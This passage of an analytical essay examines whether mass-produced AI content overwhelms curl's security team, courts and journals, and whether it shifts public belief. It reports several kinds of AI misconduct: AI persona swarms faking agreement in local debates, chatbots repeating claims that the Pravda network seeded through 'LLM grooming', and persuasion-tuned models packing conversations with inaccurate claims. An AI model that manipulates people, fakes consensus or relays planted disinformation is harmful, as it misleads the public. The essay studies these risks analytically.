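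By then many people were sending in whatever a chatbot told them. In a May 2025 post that Willison reproduces, Stenberg wrote that the project had not received any valid reports made with AI help. He announced instant bans for anyone who sent slop, and compared the situation to a denial-of-service attack. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) reported that the team was getting about two reports a week. About 20% were AI slop, and about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Some of the rest also looked machine-written, though he couldn't be sure.

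Three or four people looked at each report, for anything from half an hour to three hours each. That is between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. At a rate of one genuine vulnerability in 20 reports, the team spent

20 × 1.5 = 30 hours to 20 × 12 = 240 hours

of reading for each one it found. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had about three hours a week for curl altogether, so one false report could use up a volunteer's whole week.

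He considered charging a fee to submit a report, but thought it would be hostile for an open project and a nuisance to run. Bans did little, since people could open new accounts. On 1 February 2026 the project ended its rewards. AI was already proving useful to curl when other people used it. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk that month in which Stenberg complained about the junk reports but acknowledged that AI tools had found flaws that other tools missed.

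### When the reports became correct

The reports changed in March 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Almost everyone submitting reports still used AI, but the results were now mostly very good.

Ending the rewards may have driven away people who only wanted money, but it can't explain why more reports than ever came in afterward. When Stenberg asked maintainers of other projects whether they saw the same trend, people from more than 25 projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and git. They gave no comparable counts, but a change across so many projects points to better AI tools.

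Stenberg (2026) told curl's mailing list that on one Thursday in May the project received 18 reports in 24 hours, a number that would have taken two months to arrive two years earlier. By the end of that month the average was more than one a day. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending nearly all his time on them. For each report, he checks the claim, judges its importance, writes a fix, traces when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory and discusses the work with the person who reported it. His wife had begun to worry about his hours, and he was worried about his colleagues.

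A rough comparison shows that better reports did not help because the team had much more to fix and no fewer useless reports to read. In the first half of 2025, it received two reports a week, and 5% of them identified real vulnerabilities, or one every ten weeks. In May 2026, it received seven a week, and about 15.5% identified real vulnerabilities, or slightly more than one every week. According to a later post, about another 43% of the year's reports identified ordinary bugs, which adds three more repairs a week. That leaves about three reports a week that identified nothing wrong, compared with at most two in 2025.

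Even reports from the best systems needed checking. In May, curl received the results of a scan with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours checking them and was left with one, which was minor. Soon afterwards, a security engineer from Trail of Bits, who seems to have been using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl's code and reported 22 issues, of which the team had confirmed one by 12 June (Stenberg, 2026).

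In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, which Stenberg (2026) calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days they felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing the improvements that the reports had crowded out. No worried company bought a support contract. The programme that assigns public identification numbers to vulnerabilities had warned them that its rules require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours, but nothing came up that tested this, so the duty to respond turned out to be less strict than it had felt, at least for that month.

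The risk became clearer after the team returned. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported the most serious flaw in curl since 2023, found with a new AI scanner. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Most reports concern trivial faults, but someone has to open each one to learn whether it is serious. If the same report had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited a month, and anyone with a similar tool could have found the flaw in that time.

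Stenberg would like to ignore the least serious vulnerabilities but says he can't, because if curl refuses to register a real one, someone else can appeal and have it registered anyway. On 26 October the project therefore began handling all but the serious reports in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg writes that the large number of reports is the only reason for this change and that every key maintainer feels overloaded. He accepts that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before users get the fixes.

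Ten days later curl received a single email from Anthropic's scanner, which a maintainer had signed the project up for. It listed 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg goes through what became of the 45:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So 41 of the 45 described something that needed fixing. When he wrote, the team had not yet dealt with 11 of those or started to analyse the other 23 bugs. By then it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the reward programme had paid for in more than six years.

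A backlog of 11 is not large for a project that merged over 200 bug fixes in about three weeks that autumn. Curl's developers write fixes quickly, but only a few people know the code well enough to judge whether a fault is dangerous. Curl is also unusually well run, with a founder who works on it at least 50 hours a week. A smaller project that received 45 such findings in one morning might take months to deal with them.

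A large volume of reports can therefore cause harm even when the reports are good. Curl dealt with bad reports by banning people and withdrawing the money, but it can't treat good reports that way, because they describe flaws that should be fixed. Users have benefited from the fixes, and the harm so far has fallen on the maintainers. It is less clear whether the case also shows that AI can do harm without superior intelligence. A competent security researcher could have found most of these minor flaws one at a time, and the team could have handled two reports a week. But experts had examined this code for decades without finding the flaws, and the AI systems that found them are far better at this work than most programmers.

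Many of the faults would also never have caused anyone a problem. Stenberg says that AI tools try strange combinations of options that real users are unlikely to choose, and describe the results at exhausting length. He thinks it is reasonable to reconsider curl's place in Anthropic's programme if the findings remain this trivial, even though nine out of ten were right.

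## Whether mass-produced content changes what people believe

Unlike courts, members of the public can ignore what they receive, and they never see most of what machines produce. Mass-produced content could still affect what they believe by repeating a claim so often that they accept it, or by keeping them from finding information that would have changed their minds.

### Flooding as censorship

The mass-produced political content that researchers know most about was written by people, not machines. Journalists and scholars long believed that the Chinese government hired as many as 2 million people to defend it online under false names. The public called them the "50c party" because of a rumour that they earned 50 Chinese cents a post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this belief in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, using emails leaked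 from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people.

The emails contained 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014. Government employees had written nearly all of them, apparently as part of their normal jobs, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents a post. The employees almost never argued with critics, and a random sample of 200 posts included no such arguments and no taunting of foreign countries. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The researchers found much the same pattern in posts from accounts they identified in 100 other counties.

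Officials also posted in bursts, eight of which contain about 80% of the leaked posts. Several followed events that might have brought crowds onto the streets. On the day of one email about riots in the Xinjiang region, the district reported to its superiors within hours that it had produced hundreds of posts, on subjects that included local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to change the subject, because arguing with critics would have kept people discussing it.

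The researchers estimate that officials across China wrote 448 million such posts a year, but they had to extrapolate from one district. Applying that district's rate of 0.53 posts per internet user directly to China's 618 million users gives about 328 million. The researchers' total is higher because they extrapolated to the province first and used two different counts of its internet users.

The 448 million posts are a small share of everything people post. King and colleagues estimate that slightly more than half went to government websites. The other 212 million were among about 80 billion posts on commercial sites, or roughly one in 380. (The paper gives one in 178, which is correct only if all 448 million went to commercial sites.) So few posts would hardly distract anyone if they were spread evenly, so any effect must come from concentrating them on particular days and topics. The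 researchers could not measure how well the distraction worked.

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, has a broader theory of why it might. Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they publish, and the government mostly uses it on journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, as when the government blocks foreign websites. Flooding adds so much other material that people need more time to find what matters. Roberts compares both friction and flooding to a tax, because the information remains available to anyone willing to spend the time or money to get it.

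A small calculation shows who pays. Suppose one post in ten about a town mentions a chemical leak, and a resident reads 20 posts chosen at random. The chance that she learns of the leak is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If officials triple the total number of posts by adding tributes to martyrs, only one post in 30 mentions the leak, and her chance of seeing a mention falls to 49%, though nobody has told her anything false. A neighbour who is worried enough to read 100 posts still has a 97% chance, so the added posts have little effect on a determined reader.

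Most of the evidence for this theory concerns friction. Surveys found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents in China used a virtual private network (VPN), the usual way around the blocks, and many of the others thought it was too much trouble or had no reason to. But when the government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, people who were used to having it downloaded VPNs, and Roberts and a co-author believe the downloads numbered in the millions. If flooding works the same way, it should keep casual readers away from a story but fail when people badly want to know. That is a reasonable inference, but a blocked website is harder to get past than one crowded with other content.

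Flooding may provoke less backlash than punishment. Roberts told the political scientist Henry Farrell that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious (Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*). Her surveys and experiments suggest that people often get angry when they notice censorship.

The Chinese programme needed no AI, and the researchers found strong signs that a person wrote each post. AI may add little for a government that can already assign the work to its staff, but it would make more difference to a company, a campaign or a small state without thousands of officials to spare.

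### Repetition and fake crowds

Russian propaganda, unlike the Chinese posts, tries to make people believe things. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND Corporation, describes it as fast, high in volume, spread through many channels and made without regard for the truth. It doesn't need to be consistent, so different outlets can offer incompatible explanations of the same event.

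They give several psychological reasons why this might persuade. People find a claim more believable when it seems to come from many sources, and repetition makes it more familiar and so more plausible. People also tend to keep the first version they hear, which favours propagandists who publish very fast because they don't check anything. The evidence for these effects comes mostly from experiments on persuasion in general, so it makes it plausible that the Russian campaigns worked but doesn't measure whether they did.

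The messages that Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter around the 2016 US election seem to have changed very little. A study cited in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy", a paper with 22 authors including Nick Bostrom and Gary Marcus, argues that AI could remove some of the limits on influence operations. It warns about swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep a stable identity and memory, pursue a shared goal in different words, and adjust to the responses they get. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they posted near-identical messages on a schedule. Thousands of AI personas could join separate communities, behave like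 ordinary members for months, and then appear to agree with one another.

A few fake accounts can make a minority view look like the majority view in a small discussion. Suppose 20 people comment on a plan for a new road and 8 of them support it. If ten AI personas join in and all support it, apparent support rises from 40% to 60% (18 of 30). People who take their neighbours' views as evidence may then change their own, although one operator controls all ten personas. Ten accounts would have little effect on a national debate, but they could sway opinion in a neighbourhood group or in the comments on a local newspaper's site.

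Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. They cite AI-generated fakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but these are evidence that people used the technology, not that it changed opinions. The swarm also supports the volume argument less well than the Chinese posts do, because getting a community to accept thousands of strangers as members takes social skill that producing thousands of comments does not.

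### The objection from demand

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that increasing the supply of misinformation doesn't lead people to consume much more of it. False stories are already plentiful, free and mostly unread, so adding more wouldn't meet an unmet demand. In the wealthy democracies researchers have studied, the average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small, vocal group consumes most of it. Its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply.

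They make a similar argument about quality. Because people see far more reliable information than misinformation, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the overall balance in its favour. For example, if a reader sees 50 reliable articles for each misleading one, making every reliable article 1% more convincing has about as much total effect as making the misleading one 50% more convincing. They also doubt that personalised messages will change much, because getting messages to people costs more than writing them.

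Simon and his co-authors argue strongly against the simplest fear, that twice as many false articles will produce twice as many false beliefs. Their argument is weaker against flooding as Roberts describes it. They and Roberts both start from people's limited attention, but they conclude that people will ignore most additional falsehoods, while Roberts concludes that additional posts can crowd out other material. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether the new material appears where people already look. A few hundred posts at the top of a local discussion might displace other posts, even though ten million articles on unknown websites will not displace anything.

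The 2023 paper also leaves open what happens in poorer or less free countries, as it acknowledges, and it deals mainly with averages. A small group that wants misinformation can still do damage if AI keeps it better supplied or better organised. The paper set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people and then mislead them. That assumption looks dated now that many people give AI their attention every day. By 2026 a quarter of respondents in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries used AI daily, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*.

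### Half the uploads and hardly any of the listeners

Music gives an unusually clear comparison between how much AI produces and how much people use, because streaming services count both. The French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on its busiest days. But they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, as Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports for the company. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which typically means that an uploader has bots play a track to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, real listening to AI tracks makes up at least

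1% × 0.15 = 0.15% and at most 3% × 0.15 = 0.45%

of all streams. The upper figure would be higher if fraud was well below 85%, since the company gives that number as a maximum.

Uploads of AI music have risen without a matching rise in listening. In the spring of 2026, AI tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads to Deezer and less than 3% of streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). By October the upload share had risen further, and Deezer still put the share of streams at 1% to 3%. This is what Simon, Altay and Mercier would predict, but Deezer has also kept detected AI tracks out of its recommendations since 2025, so its figures reflect both what listeners want and what Deezer recommends.

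Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In Deezer's survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Most people with such a track probably didn't know it. In a 2025 test, 97% of listeners failed to tell two AI songs from a human one.

But "at least one" is a low bar. Suppose each new subscriber brought 500 tracks, and AI tracks were spread evenly among them. If AI made only one track in 600, the share of subscribers with at least one would be

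1 − (599/600)^500 ≈ 57%.

Most people could have come across AI music even if it makes up a sixth of 1% of what they keep. Hearing a song once hardly matters, but seeing a false medical claim once could be enough to do harm, so a small share of attention isn't always reassuring.

The fraudulent streams also show that mass-produced content can do harm even when nobody hears it. Streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to plays, so bots that play machine-made songs can take income from human musicians. Deezer withholds payment for the manipulated streams it detects. It also sells its detection technology, which gives it a reason to emphasise the problem.

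Search results show a similar gap for written articles. About half of new English-language articles are written mainly by AI, but *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that AI had written only 14% of the articles on the first two pages of Google results in June 2025. The study used more than 31,000 search terms. AI had written 7% of the articles in first place, and 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI search tool.

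The detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for both errors lowers the 14% to

(14 − 4.2) ÷ (100 − 4.2 − 0.6) ≈ 10%.

The detector classified 4.7% of the ranking news articles as AI-written with high confidence, so the true share of AI articles among top news results may be small.

However, the comparison with half of new articles exaggerates the gap because search results also include old pages. If half of the ranking articles were older than ChatGPT, AI would have written about 20% of the newer ones rather than 10%. The two estimates also rely on different detectors. The count of new articles used Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Google still seems to favour human articles, but by a factor of two or three rather than five. The result may depend heavily on the search engine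 and the subject, as He and Govindan's much higher figures for how-to questions on Bing suggest.

### Two election years

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted that AI would flood voters with convincing lies. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence afterwards and concluded that the predicted effects did not happen and traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Both had helped write the 2023 objection, so their review is not an independent test of it. Their conclusion is also about large effects. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect whether AI had moved half a percent of voters, which can be enough to decide a close race.

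Nieman Lab, citing figures gathered by Poynter, reported that $187 million went into promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. If that count is right, the 2024 total was only about $60,000, which makes 2024 a weak test of paid AI advertising.

The $187 million measures reach more than volume. AI makes ads cheap to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to show them to voters. Spending on this scale therefore fits the view that distribution is still the bottleneck. Paid promotion also lets a campaign reach people who aren't looking for its message, which most mass-produced content can't do.

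Researchers can't tell from a spending total whether the ads changed any votes. They would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them. Even a clear effect wouldn't necessarily be due to AI, because campaigns would otherwise have spent much of the money on conventional ads. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare an AI-made ad with the ad the campaign would have run instead. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, and in those cases the difference may be close to zero.

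### Many facts in one conversation

Experiments can measure persuasion much better than elections can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set so far, in which 76,977 people discussed political issues, 707 in all, with 19 language models. The team compared people's opinions to find which models and methods persuaded most.

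Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically for persuasion, and up to 27% more persuasive when given the right instructions, according to University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). These are relative increases, so a conversation that normally moved opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale would move them by about 12 after a 51% improvement. Model size mattered much less, so a small model that anyone can download might become highly persuasive with the right training.

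The most persuasive models packed their arguments with checkable claims. This feature accounted for about half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model told to produce as many facts as possible may run out of relevant true ones, so the drop in accuracy doesn't mean people prefer false claims.

It is hard to say whether this is persuasion by volume or by skill. The number of claims matters, and it makes them hard to check even in a single conversation. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims in ten minutes and 5 are wrong. At three minutes per claim, the listener would need an hour to find the errors, and few people would spend it. A fast-talking human can do something similar, but probably couldn't produce 20 relevant figures about any of 707 issues on request. The models were drawing on a breadth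 of knowledge that no person has.

Both ability and quantity seem to contribute to the effect under the working test for telling volume from intelligence. The effect would probably shrink if each conversation were only as good as an average person's, or if the model made only as many claims as a person could. The small role of model size is evidence against the idea that persuasion requires superior general intelligence, but not against the idea that it requires skill.

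In these experiments, models put many claims into one conversation with a person who had agreed to take part, whereas a flood of posts spreads many messages among people who mostly ignore them. The experiments therefore don't show that a million posts would persuade anybody. They are more relevant to chatbots that people consult by choice, because whoever controls one could reach a large audience without mass posting.

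### Articles written for chatbots

A propagandist who doesn't control a popular chatbot might still influence its answers by filling the web with material for it to draw on. Schroeder and colleagues think the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, already does this. The network copies the same articles across hundreds of addresses. Its pages are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, so they seem to be meant for the programs that collect text for AI systems. The practice is known as LLM grooming, after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on.

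The network could affect chatbots in two ways. A developer might train a model on its articles, or a chatbot might find one while searching the web to answer a question. The effect of training would be hard to remove, but it would take many of the network's articles to influence a model also trained on many reliable ones. Search works faster, and one article may be enough if the chatbot finds nothing better.

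NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in several ways. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard also reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure later that year, in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots a different set of questions and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of the answers that referred to the sites included a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The sites tended to appear in answers to narrow questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers concluded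 that gaps in the available information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

The two results conflict less than the percentages suggest. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network had promoted, so its failure rate of one third applies to hard questions, not to what an ordinary user would experience. Neither test shows that the number of articles affected the results. If no one else has written about an invented event, one false article may be as effective as a hundred copies.

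Volume could still help a propagandist cover more subjects. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day can invent details about thousands of minor events, most of which reliable journalists won't have covered. Simon, Altay and Mercier describe a situation where supply is already plentiful and adding more makes no difference, but for an obscure question, supply may matter more than almost anything else. Few people ask any one such question, so the harm would have to come from many of them together. Both tests used models from 2025, so they can't show how often today's chatbots make the same mistake.

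### Doubting what is true

Mass-produced false stories could make people more doubtful of everything, even if they never believe any of them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may even welcome having their fake accounts exposed, because learning about fake accounts makes people suspicious of real ones.

A 2024 experiment by Sacha Altay, Benjamin Lyons and Ariana Modirrousta-Galian comes close to testing whether mass-produced content changes what people believe. They showed 2,735 Americans true and false headlines, varying the proportion that was false from 17% to 83%. People who saw more false headlines were just as good at telling true from false, and rated headlines as no less accurate. But they trusted the news less afterwards and were more overconfident about their own judgement. The experiment forced people to look at the headlines, whereas in ordinary life most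 would see few false ones. Still, it suggests that a large volume of false news could damage trust without making people believe it.

Warnings about misinformation can have a similar drawback. In a 2024 study, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media coverage of misinformation and tips for spotting false news on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They found that all three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also true ones.

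When most information is true, general suspicion can leave people worse informed. Suppose someone sees 95 true claims and 5 false ones, and believes 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. She correctly accepts 76 claims and correctly rejects 3, for a total of 79. After hearing a lot about AI fakes, she believes only 70% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. She now believes one false claim instead of two, but judges only 70.5 claims correctly on average. If 50 of the 100 claims were false, the same increase in suspicion would raise her total from 70 to 75.

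Distrust also helps people who want to deny something true, an effect called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When a politician dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation, support for the politician rose. The same denial did not work against video, but the experiments took place before AI could easily make convincing video, when viewers had better reason to trust what they saw. Simon, Altay and Mercier regard the evidence for the liar's dividend as limited and point out that politicians denied real recordings long before generative AI.

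## Filters, quotas, fees and machine reviewers

The argument's fifth premise is that remedies do not restore the balance between how much arrives and how much people can check. Email is the longest-running test of this, because sending a message has cost almost nothing for decades. The security company Kaspersky classed 56% of global email traffic as spam in 2017 (Bisson, 2018) and 44.99% in 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026). About half of all email has been spam for years, and people still rely on email every day.

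### How email stayed usable

Mail services judge both the message and its sender. A content filter compares the message's words, links and attachments with those in messages that users have marked as junk. The service also records complaints about each server and domain, and it blocks or hides mail from the worst ones. Digital signatures let it confirm that a message came from the domain in the address, so a spammer can't benefit from a bank's good record by forging its address. Sender reputation saves a great deal of checking, because one judgement covers all of a sender's mail.

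Suppose someone gets 1,000 messages, 450 of them spam, and the filter catches 99% of the spam. Four or five spam messages then reach an inbox with 550 real ones. If spammers sent ten times as much, about 45 would get through and make up about 8% of the inbox, which would be annoying, but email would still work.

Filtering causes problems for honest users. Genuine messages end up in junk folders, and large services may refuse mail from people who run their own small servers because those servers have no track record. This pushes users towards a few big providers, whose filters then determine what most people see. Some dangerous mail also gets through or has to be caught later. Kaspersky counted more than 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before.

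AI has changed spam less than one might expect. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, studied unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They measured their detector's false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT, which they assumed people had written (KBI.Media, *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*). By the end of the period, AI was writing 51% of the spam but only about 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, calls the study the first academic work to measure AI's role in spam and phishing.

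*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, does not find the 51% worrying as long as the spam remains text. Spammers use AI to correct their grammar and test different versions of a message. Writing was never much of an expense, since they could send one message to a million people. Their main problem was getting it delivered, and AI-written text doesn't improve the reputation of the server that sends it. However, the study covered only emails already known to be unwanted, so it can't show how many AI-written messages people took for ordinary mail.

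### Where a spam filter would do harm

Email filters can afford mistakes because most of them are cheap. If a shop's newsletter goes missing, hardly anybody suffers, and a friend who gets no reply can call. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a genuine item does K times as much harm as letting a bad one through. Rejecting an item is then worthwhile only if

chance that the item is bad > K ÷ (K + 1).

For a newsletter, K might be 20, so the filter should reject a message once its confidence reaches about 95%. For a lawsuit or a report of a serious security flaw, K might be 10,000, and the required confidence would be 99.99%. No detector of AI text comes close to that on a single document. Even a perfect detector would only determine whether AI wrote the text, and AI-written reports can be true.

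A filter can still help with such items if it only decides the order in which people read them. Neil Clarke's separate queue at *Clarkesworld* works this way, so a wrongly suspected author waits days or weeks longer but can still be published. However, somebody still has to read the second queue.

Spam filtering is also easier because a spammer has to send many messages to earn anything, which soon gives the server a bad record. Courts and journals often have less to go on, since most people who sue without a lawyer do so once or twice in their lives, and a first-time author has no record. Where accounts are free, people can also escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, as curl's maintainers found when they tried bans. Spam filtering is therefore good evidence that people can manage a flood of near-worthless messages from persistent senders, but weak evidence that courts, journals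 or security teams could manage one.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. The rule covers every subject, and rejected papers count towards it. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, she writes, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it.

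The limit is mainly meant to share moderators' time more fairly. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of that time, so other people's papers "can be delayed for days or weeks" (Gault, 2026). arXiv also complained of papers with little substance and of authors who split one study into several articles.

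arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, as Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, reports. The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 come to about 135 for each of them. With the same number of moderators, the 17,271 papers of November 2022 would have come to 58. Each paper can also take longer to assess. According to Data & Society, moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day, which is no longer enough to catch the hollow papers.

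arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. Its one-year ban for unchecked AI text requires "incontrovertible evidence", which according to CERN Courier (2026) can be a leftover note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. An author can avoid the ban by spending a few minutes removing such traces, and the paper may be no better afterwards.

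The new limit counts papers only against the person who submits them, not their co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi points out that paper mills can do the same, and that arXiv's guidance advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. She thinks the limit mostly hurts honest researchers, such as a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Because a rejection uses up half the month's allowance, she also expects cautious authors to hold back unusual work.

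Avasthi would rather target the few authors who cause the trouble, but finding them would take up the moderators' time that arXiv is trying to save. The limit is easy to apply because nobody has to judge the work, but for the same reason it also restricts authors who cause no trouble.

The early result looks poor. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, and prolific authors told Times Higher Education that their output has an innocent explanation. October is a day longer than September, however, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%:

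42,152 ÷ 31 ≈ 1,360, compared with 40,363 ÷ 30 ≈ 1,345.

Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average. The limit may have slowed them a little, or October may just have been quieter than the trend implied.

A limit on each person was unlikely to reduce the total much. Suppose 300 people had been sending ten papers a month each. Limiting them to two each would remove 2,400 papers a month, or about 6% of September's total, and one month of ordinary growth would replace half of those. The limit could still achieve its stated aim if good papers now wait less, but the October total doesn't measure waiting times.

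Elise Cutts argues that slower publication may be good for science. She compares limits on publication to a pen-pal app that delays each letter according to the distance it has to travel. On the app, she wrote more carefully when she couldn't send a correction at once, and she received fewer letters. Some journals and conferences have introduced similar limits. The Center for Open Science went further in August 2025 and indefinitely stopped taking submissions to its general preprint server. This removed the overload by closing the service, as the fifth premise predicts.

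### Charging for each submission

A fee can discourage weak submissions without anyone having to read them. Suppose a successful submission is worth 1,000 to its author and the fee is 20. An author with a 1% chance of success can expect to gain

1% × 1,000 = 10,

so submitting isn't worth the fee. An author with a 20% chance can expect to gain 200 and will gladly pay. Anyone whose chance is below 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% stays away. Without the fee, someone with AI could send 100 hopeless papers at almost no cost and expect one success worth 1,000. With the fee, the same batch costs 2,000 and loses money.

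The right fee depends on the prize and on how well reviewers do their job. If a university pays a bonus that raises the prize to 5,000, even a 1% chance is worth 50 and the fee no longer deters anybody. The fee also fails if AI makes weak papers look better and their chance of acceptance rises to 3%. A fee reduces the amount of checking needed but can't replace it, because it only works while reviewers reject most bad work.

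Several recent economic models support charging fees. Achim considers a fee that rises with a paper's scope, which would discourage imitators without giving reviewers more to read. In his example with two kinds of researcher, this fee gives the same result as if the editor could see each paper's quality, provided that papers are cheap enough to produce. He also considers a market in which authors pay for the reviewing they use, where cheaper research increases the total benefit net of production and reviewing costs.

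Achim summarises other work that supports similar conclusions. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) find that fees set at the best level can prevent the losses that a surge of AI-assisted submissions would otherwise cause. Atasu (2026) examines fees together with payments to reviewers and separate review tracks. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe a vicious circle in which more submissions make reviewing less accurate, which encourages people to submit even more. Liu and Tan (2026) study how more precise reviewing can break this circle.

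These are theoretical results, and a real editor wouldn't know the chances and rewards needed to set the best fee. Cotton showed in 2013 that a delay can also discourage weak submissions, since authors with poor prospects are less willing to wait for an answer. But a delay wastes everyone's time, whereas a journal can spend the money from a fee on reviewers.

Fees can also exclude people who have little to gain. A volunteer who reports a software flaw may value a fix at 50. If the report has a 20% chance of being right and useful, her expected gain is only 10, so a fee of 20 deters her just as it deters a spammer. Others may have good prospects but be unable to afford the fee. Refunding it for successful submissions helps a little, but authors still have to pay first, and most good papers get rejected somewhere. Clarke decided against a fee because of the risk of losing honest authors.

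US federal courts provide some evidence of how fees work in practice. Filing a civil suit costs about $400, unless the court waives the fee because the person can't afford it. The number of suits involving people without lawyers still rose by nearly 80% between the 2005–2022 average and 2025. This fits the calculation, since a claimant who hopes for $50,000 will pay $400 for anything better than a 0.8% chance. A fee high enough to stop the growth would also keep out many people with good claims.

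### Knowing who is sending

A limit per person works only if one person can't pose as many. Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being. A service might check a passport, scan a face or an iris, or ask existing members to vouch for new ones. Cryptography can let people prove that they have passed such a check without revealing their name each time.

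Personhood checks would help most where the harm comes from faking how many people are taking part, as with the ten AI personas in a local debate or a million invented comments to an agency. They would do less for journals and courts, where many of the extra submissions come from real people who use AI. A person with a valid credential can still submit a paper that a chatbot wrote. A group can also pay people to lend their credentials, so the checks mainly make fake crowds more expensive.

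The programmer evancz, in *How to reduce AI slop*, would verify the writing itself. His proposal starts with keyboards that digitally sign each key press, so that a website could accept only text that someone had typed. Companies that run fake accounts would then at least need some keyboards, as he puts it. But anybody could copy out a chatbot's answer. Typing a paper of 8,000 words at 50 words a minute takes

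8,000 ÷ 50 = 160 minutes.

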